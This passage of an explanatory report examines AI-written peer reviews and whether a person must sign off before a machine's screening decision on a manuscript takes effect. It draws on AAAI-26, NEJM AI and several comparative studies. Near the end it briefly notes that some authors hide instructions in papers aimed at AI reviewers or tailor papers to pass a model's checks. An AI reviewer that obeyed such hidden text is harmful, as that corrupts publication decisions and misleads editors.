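# Human Sign-Off in Automated Manuscript Screening

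## How submissions are screened, and what a human sign-off is

Academic journals choose what to publish through peer review, in which researchers in the field read a manuscript and advise an editor whether to accept it. In computer science, large annual conferences select papers in much the same way and carry much of the prestige that journals have in other fields. Screening means the checks and judgements that decide whether a submission enters full peer review or stays in it. Software has checked submissions for plagiarism and flaws in method since at least the 2010s, according to Verma (2026) in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*. With large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, software can now attempt more, up to writing a full review of a paper.

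A machine's output can count against a paper before any editor has read it, and venues have to decide whether a person must agree first. Human sign-off is a requirement that a named person examine a case and confirm the decision before it takes effect. An editor who approves a list of 500 rejections without opening the papers has not met this requirement. Without it, a venue may end up with an AI-only pathway, where a submission can fail or pass without any person examining it.

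Venues are tempted to drop the person because they receive so many submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, drew more than 30,000 initial submissions, up from about 15,000 the year before. That figure counts abstracts, which authors register before the full paper is due. The conference's program chairs, who run the selection of papers and answer for its decisions, counted nearly 26,000 submitted papers in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026). They still needed a committee of more than 28,000 people. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, grew from 9,467 submissions in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from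 the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

The steepest recent growth figures come from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without peer review and volunteer moderators screen them. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced a new limit on submitters. Monthly submissions therefore doubled in eight years, then nearly doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. From October 1 each submitter may post at most two papers a month, with no more than three active at once, according to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* Boboris called the limit a stopgap. October still set a record of 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's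 *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has an extra day, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%, so the cap may have had some effect, though one month of data is too little to tell.

### From upload to first decision

The first check on a manuscript is usually the journal's submission form, which some journals set to block an upload until the author has supplied the required files and disclosures. A text-matching tool may also compare the manuscript with published work. Scholastica's *Managing More Submissions in the Age of AI* describes these steps. It is an interview with the head of a company that sells such software, so it is a better guide to the workflow than to how well the tools perform. After these steps, a staff member does the technical checks. At some journals one person does them all, so extra submissions add to that person's workload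 first.

Next an editor looks at the paper and may reject it without sending it to reviewers, which is called desk rejection. Reiter, an editor at the computational linguistics journal TACL, writes in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* that the journal desk-rejects two-thirds of submissions in some months. Either an editor-in-chief or an action editor (the editor handling the paper) makes the decision, and a second editor checks it unless the paper is rejected for its format. Editors typically spend 10 to 15 minutes on a paper they reject as unclear or too weak to have a real chance. Reiter concedes that unusual or interdisciplinary work is more likely than incremental work to be rejected at this stage. If a paper is not desk-rejected, the editor invites reviewers, waits for their reports and makes the first decision on the merits.

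A conference has the same tasks but a single deadline, so the papers all arrive together. Authors upload them to OpenReview, a web platform for peer review. The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook requires a single PDF in the official style, with at most nine pages of content and no information that identifies the authors. NeurIPS desk-rejects papers that break the anonymity rule and may desk-reject those that exceed the page limit. Verma notes that the AAAI-26 organisers removed papers that failed such requirements before review, and that 22,977 main-track papers went forward.

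A matching system then assigns papers to reviewers. AAAI-26 ran the reviewing in two phases. In the first, reviewers worked from August 12 to September 1, 2025. Under the timetable AAAI gave its reviewers, senior committee members made their recommendations by September 6 and area chairs by September 8. (An area chair is a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers and recommends decisions.) Rejections went out on September 15. AAAI (2025) originally planned three reviewers per paper in this phase, according to its timetable for authors. In practice, each paper got at least two human reviewers and, in the main track, one AI-written review without scores or a recommendation. Authors whose papers were rejected in this phase had no chance to reply. Such a rejection is a form of screening because it decides whether the paper stays in, but it is not a desk rejection, since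 reviewers have read the paper.

Screening continues after reviewers receive the paper. NeurIPS asks reviewers to report major format or anonymity problems that earlier checks missed, and it can desk-reject a paper at any point if the authors have also sent it to another venue. Machine-written text also enters at later stages. Under the *Call for Papers* for AISTATS, a statistics and machine-learning conference in May 2027, authors were to receive an AI review alongside the human ones on November 16, 2026.

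### Rules, integrity and merit

Automated judgements differ in how a person could check them. Rule checks are the simplest, because a paper either has a required statement or lacks it, and a person who doubts the software can open the file and look. Format is the most common ground for desk rejection at TACL and, by Reiter's account, the least controversial. Applying format rules can still involve some discretion. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to worry about a paper that runs a few lines over the limit, so a tool that enforced the limit strictly would flag papers the conference would still review.

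Integrity flags concern how the authors made the paper: invented references, duplicated images, copied passages, undisclosed AI-written text. A flag is a tool's signal that a paper may break a rule or fall below a standard, and it is not yet a decision. Knowledgespeak's *AI Integrity Screening Needs Clear Escalation Rules*, an editorial in a publishing trade newsletter, lists ordinary explanations for a flag, including standard wording, permitted reuse, overlap with the authors' own preprint and corrected files. It also recommends that publishers decide who reviews a flag, who may close it and who contacts the author, and that they record what the person reviewing it checked. In practice, a sign-off consists of these decisions and this record, since a name in a database means little if nobody can say what that person checked.

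How much that person can establish depends on the flag. If a reference may be invented, the person can search for the work. Reiter reports that the reviewing system for the main computational linguistics conferences uses software to find suspect references, then asks senior reviewers to check them by hand. An AI-text detector, a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, gives the person nothing comparable to look up. Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review* reports that the management journal *Organization Science* ran a detector over thousands of submissions and reviews to study trends, but its editors stressed that no detector is fully reliable on a single text. Reiter calls it bad practice to reject a paper on a detector's result alone. When a reader asked what the manual check consists of, the editor pointed to papers whose sentences are fine individually but whose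 paragraphs do not connect. Disconnected paragraphs are a reason to reject any paper, but they are rather weak evidence about whether a language model wrote it. In 2026, ICLR and ICML had people check automated flags before rejecting papers, while the position-paper track at NeurIPS rejected papers by detector score.

Judging merit means deciding whether the work is sound, new and worth publishing. Competent reviewers often disagree about this, so a person confirming a machine's verdict has no settled answer to compare it with. Verma led a study that had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, using the field's own reviewer guidelines. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers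 set no target acceptance rate, so the result is weak evidence of how a newer system with a stricter prompt would perform. It does show that an uncalibrated model can err by accepting too many papers, which matters when deciding where to require human sign-off.

### Where the person can stand

The most demanding arrangement has a person confirm every decision, passes as well as rejections. A less demanding one has them confirm only rejections. A venue can also have someone check a sample of the machine's output, or let the machine's decisions take effect and hear appeals afterwards. Under the definition above, only confirmation before the decision takes effect is sign-off, and it covers only the decisions that the person examines. Checking a sample leaves most decisions unexamined. Appeals are not sign-off because they come after the rejection has taken effect, and they depend on the author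 having the time and confidence to complain.

Venues combine these. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who post AI-generated material they plainly have not read, such as a paper with fabricated references or leftover chatbot text. A moderator flags the case, a section chair must independently confirm the evidence before any penalty, and the author may appeal, according to ETV Bharat (2026). AAAI-26 left all decisions to people, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), but it also checked a batch of the software's output. Biswas and colleagues report that the team ran the core stages of its review software on 30% of the papers and inspected the output by hand before processing the rest. Such a check can catch a fault that affects many reviews, but is much less likely to catch a mistake peculiar to one paper outside the batch.

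An editor who confirms only rejections can catch papers the machine wrongly rejects, but not those it wrongly passes. The case for checking only rejections is that a wrongly rejected paper leaves the process, and nobody there will look at it again unless the author protests. A wrongly passed paper goes on to reviewers and an area chair, who may still stop it, but they must then catch all the machine's mistaken passes. Suppose a conference had screened for merit with one of the four lenient models in Verma's study and asked an editor to confirm each rejection. The editor would have had almost nothing to read, and nearly every weak paper would have gone to reviewers even though the editor checked every rejection.

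Later stages can make up for much of this, but doing so takes more editorial work. Submissions to *Organization Science* have risen 42% since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The journal invited authors to revise and resubmit 3.2% of the papers that the detector scored as at least 70% AI-written, compared with 11.9% of those scored at 15% or below. To keep most of the weak papers out, it went from six deputy editors to eleven, and some of them now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, Cohen reports. Later readers also look for different things. A reviewer focused on a paper's method may notice that the method fails but have no particular reason to look up the paper's fortieth reference.

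### An invented example

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are invented, and describe no actual conference or tool.

A conference receives 20,000 submissions, of which 400 (2%) break a rule. A screening tool catches 95% of these, so it flags 380 and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 19,600 compliant papers, which adds 196 false positives. Altogether it flags 576 papers. Its precision, the share of flagged papers that break a rule, is 380 out of 576, or 66%.

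A tool that catches 95% of violations and errs on only 1% of compliant papers sounds excellent, and yet a third of its flags are wrong. The reason is that compliant papers outnumber the others by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them yields a large number of errors. In general:

precision = (share breaking the rule × share caught) ÷ (share breaking the rule × share caught + share complying × share wrongly flagged)

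The same tool's precision falls to about 32% if only 0.5% of papers break the rule, and rises to about 91% if 10% do. A program chair therefore cannot use a vendor's accuracy figures to estimate how many flags will be wrong without knowing roughly how common the violation is.

We assume a person spends ten minutes on each case and, generously, always gets it right. The sample in the table is a random 5% of all papers. For the appeals row, we assume half of all rejected authors appeal, whether or not the tool was right about their papers.

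| What the person does | Papers examined | Hours | Wrong rejections prevented or reversed | Missed violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms every decision | 20,000 | 3,333 | 196 | 20 |
| Confirms rejections only | 576 | 96 | 196 | 0 |
| Checks a 5% sample | 1,000 | 167 | about 10 | about 1 |
| Hears appeals | 288 | 48 | 98 | 0 |

Confirming the rejections takes about 29 minutes for each compliant paper saved. Also examining the other 19,424 papers takes a further 3,237 hours and finds 20 violations, or roughly 162 hours per violation. Hardly anyone would spend that long enforcing a page limit, because even if each missed paper wasted a dozen hours of reviewers' time, the total loss would be 240 hours. If the rule forbids fabricated data, reviewers' hours are a poor measure of the harm, because a missed violation can put a false result in print.

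The sample is mainly a check on the tool rather than a way to rescue individual papers, at which it looks like the least efficient option in the table. Reading 58 papers drawn from the flags alone would take under ten hours and turn up about 20 wrong flags, enough to warn the chairs that the tool should not reject papers by itself. The chairs would need to check the sample before any rejection letters went out. The roughly 176 other compliant papers would stay on the rejection list until someone read the remaining flags.

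## AAAI-26 and NEJM AI: machine-written reviews, human decisions

A screening tool like the one in the invented example returns a flag, which a person can confirm or dismiss. AAAI-26 had its software write a full review of every main-track paper, deliberately without a verdict. When it announced the pilot in May, AAAI (2025) promised that the software would replace no human reviewers and that human experts would review everything the language model wrote. The second promise was much more demanding, because the software would write nearly 23,000 reviews.

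### How the software produced a review

The software first reduced each paper's images to a standard resolution so that the file would fit within the reviewing model's input limit. It also ran a text-recognition model that turned the PDF into plain text with the equations and tables marked up. Biswas and colleagues report that in early tests the reviewing model misread mathematical notation and tables when it had only the PDF, so it received both versions.

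OpenAI's GPT-5 then went through the paper in five stages:

- Story: what problem the paper addresses, what gap it claims in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports its main claim.
- Presentation: whether a researcher could follow the paper easily.
- Evaluations: the comparisons, datasets, measures and statistics.
- Correctness: the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables.
- Significance: how the paper compares with related work, which the model looked up on the web. Its instructions were to use only published work from leading venues and to disregard preprints.

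In the evaluations and correctness stages, the model could also run Python code, for instance to test a calculation. Each stage received the results of the earlier stages.

GPT-5 then merged the findings into a draft with a fixed layout, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual mistakes, and revised it. For most papers, this self-critique was the only check on whether the criticisms were true before readers saw the review.

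A second OpenAI model, o4-mini, then checked all the finished reviews for offensive or biased passages, missing sections and anything that revealed who the authors were. It also checked for signs that the paper itself broke rules on ethics, anonymity or format. The organisers collected its judgements in a spreadsheet and inspected every flagged review by hand. They found several papers that revealed their authors through acknowledgements or links to public websites, and a few with possible ethical problems such as a breach of a software licence. Because o4-mini never saw the papers, it could flag a rude sentence in a review but could not detect that the review had misread a theorem. The people who followed up its flags were therefore mostly checking conduct and form.

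The organisers did test separately for one kind of factual error, incorrect citations. They ran 100 randomly chosen reviews, containing 1,356 citations, through GPTZero's reference checker, which flagged ten. The organisers checked these by hand and found that nine were correct and the tenth named a real paper but gave the wrong venue. Language models were known to invent references in 2025, so this is a good result, though a real reference can still fail to support the point it is cited for.

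The run took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, or under $23,000 in total, which OpenAI covered by donating credits. These figures exclude the time people spent reading the reviews. If one senior committee member and one area chair had each spent five minutes on each AI review, the reading would have taken about 3,800 hours in total.

### Who read the reviews, and when

Senior committee members and area chairs could read the clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones before deciding which papers advanced from the first phase. The AI gave no verdict for them to confirm, so they had to reach their own. In principle, this is more demanding than human sign-off, where the person starts from a proposed answer.

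A false criticism could still count against a paper. AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* told authors that they could rebut the AI review as they would a human one, and that the human reviewers would consider the reply. In practice, only authors whose papers advanced past the first phase could do this. If GPT-5 wrongly reported a gap in a proof during that phase, the senior member or area chair had to catch the error before it affected the decision, without the author's reply to help them.

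The same document made senior members responsible for excluding harmful content from the AI reviews and for flagging bias. This is presumably how AAAI meant to keep its promise that experts would review everything. Biswas and colleagues describe manual inspection of the early 30% batch and of the reviews that o4-mini flagged, but do not say how many AI reviews the senior members read closely, corrected or removed. AAAI may well have kept its promise in the sense that somebody opened each review, but that does not mean somebody checked each one.

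AAAI also planned to use AI in the later phase to summarise the reviewers' discussion for the senior member handling the paper. Omissions from a summary can affect a decision, and a busy reader is unlikely to notice them. The survey after the pilot covered only reviews.

### What authors and reviewers thought of them

The survey attached a questionnaire to each review, human or AI, and drew 5,834 responses. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they rated AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). AI reviews were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions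 (0.11). A reviewer who makes more technical points has more chances to be right or wrong, so it is unsurprising that the AI reviews both found and made more technical errors.

Participation was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented, and the team that built the system also ran the survey. Only 2,009 of the responses concerned AI reviews. The headline comparison also pools all respondents, even though authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews and only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors mark any review of their own paper harshly, pooling lowers the human scores more than the AI ones. Biswas and colleagues also compared the two groups separately and found that authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. I therefore trust the direction of the result more than its size.

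Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would likely have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. 46.6% agreed that it had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not.

The 13.8% is poor evidence that the AI reviews had little influence on decisions. Only 129 of the 1,434 committee responses about AI reviews came from the senior members and area chairs, who decided which papers advanced. Ordinary reviewers gave the rest. Reviewers also got the questionnaire at the same time as the reviews. For papers rejected in the first phase, that was when the decisions came out, so it was too late for a reviewer's change of mind to help the paper. People are also not always good at telling what has influenced them.

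The most common complaint in the 320 usable written comments was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Other frequent complaints were nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings and a shallow grasp of the paper's field. Some respondents worried that the reviews could mislead the people making decisions.

### Checking the criticisms themselves

Readers' satisfaction with a review is weak evidence that its criticisms are true. To measure what the system could catch, Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 errors in copies of 120 papers accepted at the previous year's conference, with one error per copy. They then compared the full system with a single prompt asking the same kind of model for a review.

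| Type of planted error | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The stages clearly helped, but the system still missed more than a third of the errors. Some of the misses are excusable, because two people who examined 35 of the planted errors agreed that only 22 were faults a review ought to catch. Significance and presentation were the weakest categories. In the significance category, the dedicated stage caught 53% of the errors, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

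The test counts only the faults a review catches and gives no rate of false criticisms, so a review that listed every conceivable fault would do well on it. This is the larger gap for anyone thinking of rejecting papers by machine.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They assessed whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a combined measure of the three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. Most of the AI reviewers' mistakes came from not knowing a subfield's conventions,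 losing track of material across long papers and supplements, or exaggerating minor issues.

These models are newer than the one AAAI used, and the comparison slightly favours them because the researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged almost nine. All 82 papers were also eventually published, so the study shows how well AI criticises good papers but provides little evidence of whether it can tell them from bad ones.

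The design of AAAI-26 prevented it from providing evidence on that. The software gave no scores, so nobody can count the sound papers it would have rejected. The organisers could have made that count possible with almost no extra work by recording scores and hiding them from everyone until the decisions were final, though authors might reasonably have objected after being told there would be no scores. Every main-track paper also received an AI review, so there is no comparison group to show whether the reviews changed which papers advanced.

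### NEJM AI's seven-day route

*NEJM AI*, a journal that the New England Journal of Medicine's publisher launched in 2023, gave AI reviews a larger role on far fewer papers. It tried doing without outside reviewers, who are slow and hard to find. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* (Zimmer and Bousquet, 2026), by the current and former editors of a pharmacology journal, reports that journals frequently approach 30 or 40 people to secure two reviews.

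NEJM AI's editor-in-chief, Isaac Kohane, described the process in an interview with Flora in December 2025. The editors picked preprints they thought were highly likely to be published, contacted the authors, and guaranteed a decision within seven days if they agreed to an AI reviewer. One human editor and two AI models then reviewed the paper, and the editorial board discussed it and decided. According to Zimmer and Bousquet, the models were GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

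The journal described the route in an editorial on November 26, 2025, whose appendix contains the prompts and the models' responses, according to the newsletter Scalene (2025). Outsiders can therefore check the AI reviews against the papers. AAAI withheld its exact prompts to make it harder for authors to write papers that exploit them. Both choices are defensible, but a journal that handles a few invited papers can be open more easily than a conference where thousands of authors compete for places.

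Kohane describes two papers, both randomised trials of software that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the doctor's notes. One appears to be *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial with 238 physicians that the journal put online the same day as the editorial. The human editor recommended publication with minor revisions. According to Kohane, the two models made no mistakes. One concentrated on the statistics and the other on whether the results would generalise. All three reviews agreed, and the board decided to publish, adopting recommendations from both models.

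HighWire Press' *AI and Peer Review* adds that the models caught implausible justifications for sample size and incomplete descriptions of how a trial assigned its patients. This company blog attributes the experiment to the parent journal rather than NEJM AI, so these details need some caution.

Two acceptances are very little evidence, particularly because the editors chose papers they expected to accept. Kohane reports no rejection on this route and no case in which a model's assessment differed from the editor's. Kim and colleagues list the route beside AAAI-26 as an example of AI reviewing on trial at scale, which fits the conference but overstates the scale of the journal's trial. The two papers do show that a review involving an editor, two models and a board can finish in a week when all the assessments agree.

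The publisher PLOS objects to relying on so few people. According to Knowledgespeak, it argues for at least two human experts on each paper, to cover both the subject and the methods and to guard against one person's bias or conflict of interest. *NEJM AI* can answer that its board also discusses every paper, but the board may be discussing three reviews of a manuscript that only the editor has read closely.

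A second model is also a poorer substitute for a second person than it looks. Kim and colleagues found that criticisms from two different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Most of the second model's criticisms are still new, which fits Kohane's experience, but agreement between two models is weaker confirmation than agreement between two people who reached the same view independently.

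### What the person still does

At *NEJM AI*, the editor reads the manuscript and forms an opinion to compare with the models' reviews. An AAAI-26 senior member worked mainly from other people's reviews but could consult the paper. This difference matters most when the AI review reports a serious error that no human reviewer mentions. The *NEJM AI* editor has already read the paper and can return to the passage. The AAAI-26 senior member had to open an unfamiliar proof or decide whom to believe, and had only the few days between the reviewers' deadline and their own to do this for a whole batch of papers. In nearly half of the committee responses, members credited the AI review with raising concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching, and such concerns are often difficult to verify too.

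AAAI-26 had other protection against false AI criticisms, because decision-makers also had reports from at least two people who had reviewed each paper independently of the software. *NEJM AI* did without such reviewers and relied on the editor's reading and the board. Its design saves the weeks that journals spend finding reviewers and waiting for their reports, but it saves none of the deciding editor's work, so it offers little to a conference that is short of experienced people with time to read.

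Kohane expects that shortage to ease. In *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing*, he predicted that AI would write better reviews than a large majority of current reviewers, but he told Flora that journals need to keep a seasoned reviewer-editor involved for the near future. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*, two Harvard researchers who compared AI and human reviews have since suggested that some journals could stop routinely using human reviews and have an editor decide from the paper, an AI review and the author's reply.

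## A Harvard comparison of AI and human reviews, and the case for AI-only decisions

The human reviews in the Harvard comparison were unusually good, better than what most journals get from volunteers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, took them from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on drafts before journal submission. The service picks expert reviewers from other institutions, pays them well and hides the names on both sides. It asks them to read the whole paper, write at least one and a half to two pages, and help the author revise. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

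King directs the institute that invented rapidPeer, and Worthington works there. King told Times Higher Education that they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and that the service will now have to change what it does. The result runs against their own interest, which is a modest reason to trust it.

### How the comparison worked

The sample was all 124 eligible papers that rapidPeer received between 2019 and 2026. They had 134 human reviews, since ten papers had two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper once in each of two conditions. In the matched condition, the model got the anonymised paper and the same guidelines as the human reviewers, and had no tools. In the tuned condition, it got a prompt written for an AI agent and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. The researchers wrote that prompt before any judging and never adjusted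 it to raise the scores.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews blind. The judge was from a different company so that it would not be grading a related model's work. For each paper, it first listed the topics that applied, so that a review would not lose points for failing to discuss figures when the paper had none. It then ranked the two reviews overall and by topic, and rated each review from 0 to 10.

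An AI judge may favour AI reviews because models tend to rate text written by other models more highly, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Fluent reviews can score well even when their claims about the paper are wrong, so they checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. They also had three former editors of major journals judge ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews.

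GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review higher in every pair. The former editors did so 87% of the time, or in 26 of 30 judgements if each editor ranked all ten pairs. AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed, including methods, theory, sources and weaknesses. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. The researchers report that the AI reviews did better however they analysed the data.

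The editors' preference is probably the most important of these results, because editors have to use the reviews. The sample of ten papers is small, but 26 out of 30 is a large majority. The low error rate is more surprising, since Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. The two studies used different models, papers and methods of checking, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to newer models being more accurate.

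The political scientist Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges ranked the reviews without seeing the papers. This is a fair criticism of the rankings. If a short review dwells on one flaw and a long one lists twelve others, a judge who hasn't seen the paper cannot tell whether the one flaw is fatal. The researchers' separate check of claims would catch a false statement but not an omission. Musgrave overlooks the rewritten human reviews, however, in complaining that the researchers had no test to separate form from substance.

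Musgrave then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, review the study itself. The model recommended major revisions and objected that the researchers generalised too far from a limited sample. Musgrave largely agreed, which casts some doubt on the study's conclusions but supports the premise that a model can write a useful review.

### Two medical comparisons

Two studies of medical manuscripts had conflicting results on whether AI or human reviews are better. In one, human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT did, according to King and Worthington's summary. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok, who worked on that study, concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context.

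Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, found the opposite at a cardiology journal. They took 40 manuscripts, half of which the journal had accepted, and their 77 original human reviews. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini wrote another 41 reviews. Two investigators put all the reviews into one template and removed stylistic habits that might identify the AI reviews, and two editors then scored them blind. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14, and the human reviews averaged 11.4.

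Both results could be right, because the studies measured different things. The *BMJ Open* study compared the points the reviews raised. The cardiology editors scored qualities such as balance, focus and precision, with only three possible marks for each. A review can score well on all of these and still raise fewer points.

The cardiology study is more useful for screening because it also compared each reviewer's recommendation with what the journal finally decided:

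| | AI reviews | Majority of human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the final decision | 27 of 40 (68%) | 23 of 32 (72%) |
| Recommended publishing a paper the journal accepted | 15 of 20 | 14 of 16 |
| Recommended rejecting a paper the journal rejected | 12 of 20 | 9 of 16 |
| Share of recommended rejections that the journal accepted | 5 of 17 (29%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |

The human column leaves out eight papers on which the reviewers tied. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI, because the journal's editors saw the human reviews before deciding. Zancanaro and colleagues call the AI reviews non-inferior on agreement with the final decision, but 40 papers are too few to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. The AI reviews scored much higher on review quality, yet their recommendations matched the decisions no better than the human ones did.

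### The case for letting the machine decide

Supporters of AI-only decisions can argue that AI reviews are about as good as the human reviews journals actually get, and far quicker and cheaper. This argument does not require the AI to be right every time.

In the cardiology study, an AI review took two to six minutes, while human reviews came back after a median of 17 days. Most of that time was presumably spent waiting rather than reading, but it still delays the author. King imagines a review process that takes a week and a half. Speed also makes mistakes less harmful. An author who is wrongly rejected on the day of submission can send the paper elsewhere the next morning instead of losing four months, which was the average wait for a review according to *Large language models prove helpful in peer-review process* (2023). The same article put the time spent on reviewing at more than 100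 million hours a year.

The difference in cost is just as large. AAAI-26 produced its AI reviews for less than $1 a paper. Musgrave guesses that rapidPeer's human reviews cost hundreds to thousands of dollars per submission, and calls the economic argument for machine review close to irrefutable.

Reviewers are also scarce, and some already use chatbots for part of the job. The editors of *Organization Science* found some AI use in more than 30% of their journal's reviews, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026). These reviews were harder to read and discussed data less. A journal that requires human reviewers may therefore be getting AI reviews anyway, written with whatever model and prompt each reviewer chose. If so, an official AI review with a tested prompt would be better.

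Human reviewers also miss many errors. In a 2008 experiment, 607 reviewers found only 27% of the errors that researchers had inserted into papers on clinical trials. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California has now given 15 language models the same kind of test. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, and even the weakest model found more than half. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model will not stop looking. The human reviewers were not told to list every error, so some may have stopped once they found a reason to reject the paper. One such reason is enough for a screening decision, so the 27% probably understates how well people reject bad papers, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

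The cardiology study gives only limited support for the argument that AI reviews are more consistent. Two human reviewers of the same paper agreed on whether to reject it 80% of the time, while an AI and a human agreed 87% of the time. Zancanaro and colleagues take this as a sign of greater consistency, but it does not show how often two AI reviews of the same paper agree. *Research Analysis*, a web page comparing three AI reviewers on the same papers, found an average disagreement of 2.4 points on a six-point scale. One reviewer's average score was 2.3 and another's was 4.2, so much of the disagreement may come from one being stricter. A venue could correct for that by setting a different cut-off for each AI reviewer.

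A venue that used a single model would hold every author to the same standard, whereas today a paper's acceptance depends partly on who happens to review it. But the model's mistakes would keep affecting the same kinds of paper. An author whose unusual idea annoys one reviewer can hope for a more sympathetic one at the next journal, but not if both journals use the same model. King and Worthington similarly warn that AI could make science more homogeneous, citing evidence that it leans towards conventional and majority views.

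Sign-off itself can be challenged on these grounds. It brings editors, the scarcest people, back into the process and makes every rejected author wait for them. If the model understands the paper better than an editor who has ten minutes to check it, the editor may also overturn good decisions.

### From a better review to a rejection

None of this shows that a model which writes better reviews can be left to reject papers on its own. RapidPeer told its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal or met a particular standard, and the matched AI reviews followed the same guidelines. The study therefore compared advice to authors and did not count right and wrong rejections. A long list of weaknesses helps an author revise a paper, but an editor needs to know whether any of them is bad enough to justify rejection. Musgrave makes the related point that the best human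 reviews cover only the few issues that matter.

Models have sometimes been much worse at this second task. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* compared recommendations on 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals. Human reviewers recommended rejecting 73% of them, while old versions of ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. Current models may well be stricter, and in the cardiology study the AI recommended rejection slightly more often than the human reviewers. But the right level of strictness depends on how selective the journal is, and a model can describe a paper's faults well without that information.

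The papers also differed from ordinary journal submissions, because university faculty wrote them and chose to send them to a service that would criticise them. Journals have to screen papers that are hopeless, fraudulent or largely machine-written, and the Harvard sample probably contained few of these. The study may therefore understate how useful AI could be for the most obvious cases, since a model could reject a paper with no data and invented references as easily as most people could.

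These authors also did not write their papers to please an AI reviewer, since they expected only human reviewers. Once a model can reject papers, authors will try to learn what it accepts. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that this would happen even if the AI only reported to human reviewers which checks a paper had passed. Authors would put more effort into passing the checks and less into theory or exploratory work. Some authors go further and rewrite papers specifically for AI reviewers, or hide instructions in the text.

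Averages can also hide the mistakes that matter most for rejection. The AI made a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviewers, which is very good, but one false report of a fatal flaw is enough to get a paper rejected if nobody checks it. In an advisory review, the author can explain why the criticism is wrong and ignore it.

King and Worthington do not recommend AI-only rejection either. In the option they consider most realistic, an editor makes the decision. Authors would run the journal's official AI prompt on their own paper and submit the result with their reply. The editor could then run a second AI review with private prompts, which would make it harder for authors to tailor papers to the official prompt, and consult a human reviewer if necessary. This would remove most of the reviewers' work while keeping human sign-off. It would also let authors answer false criticisms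 before the decision, which those rejected in AAAI-26's first phase could not do.

Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts the study as a limited demonstration that AI can do the reviewers' job of improving papers, but says that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor with human reviewers they trust. The claim about improving papers goes slightly too far, because King and Worthington did not measure whether following the AI's advice improved them.

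### What Hum's 98.7% means

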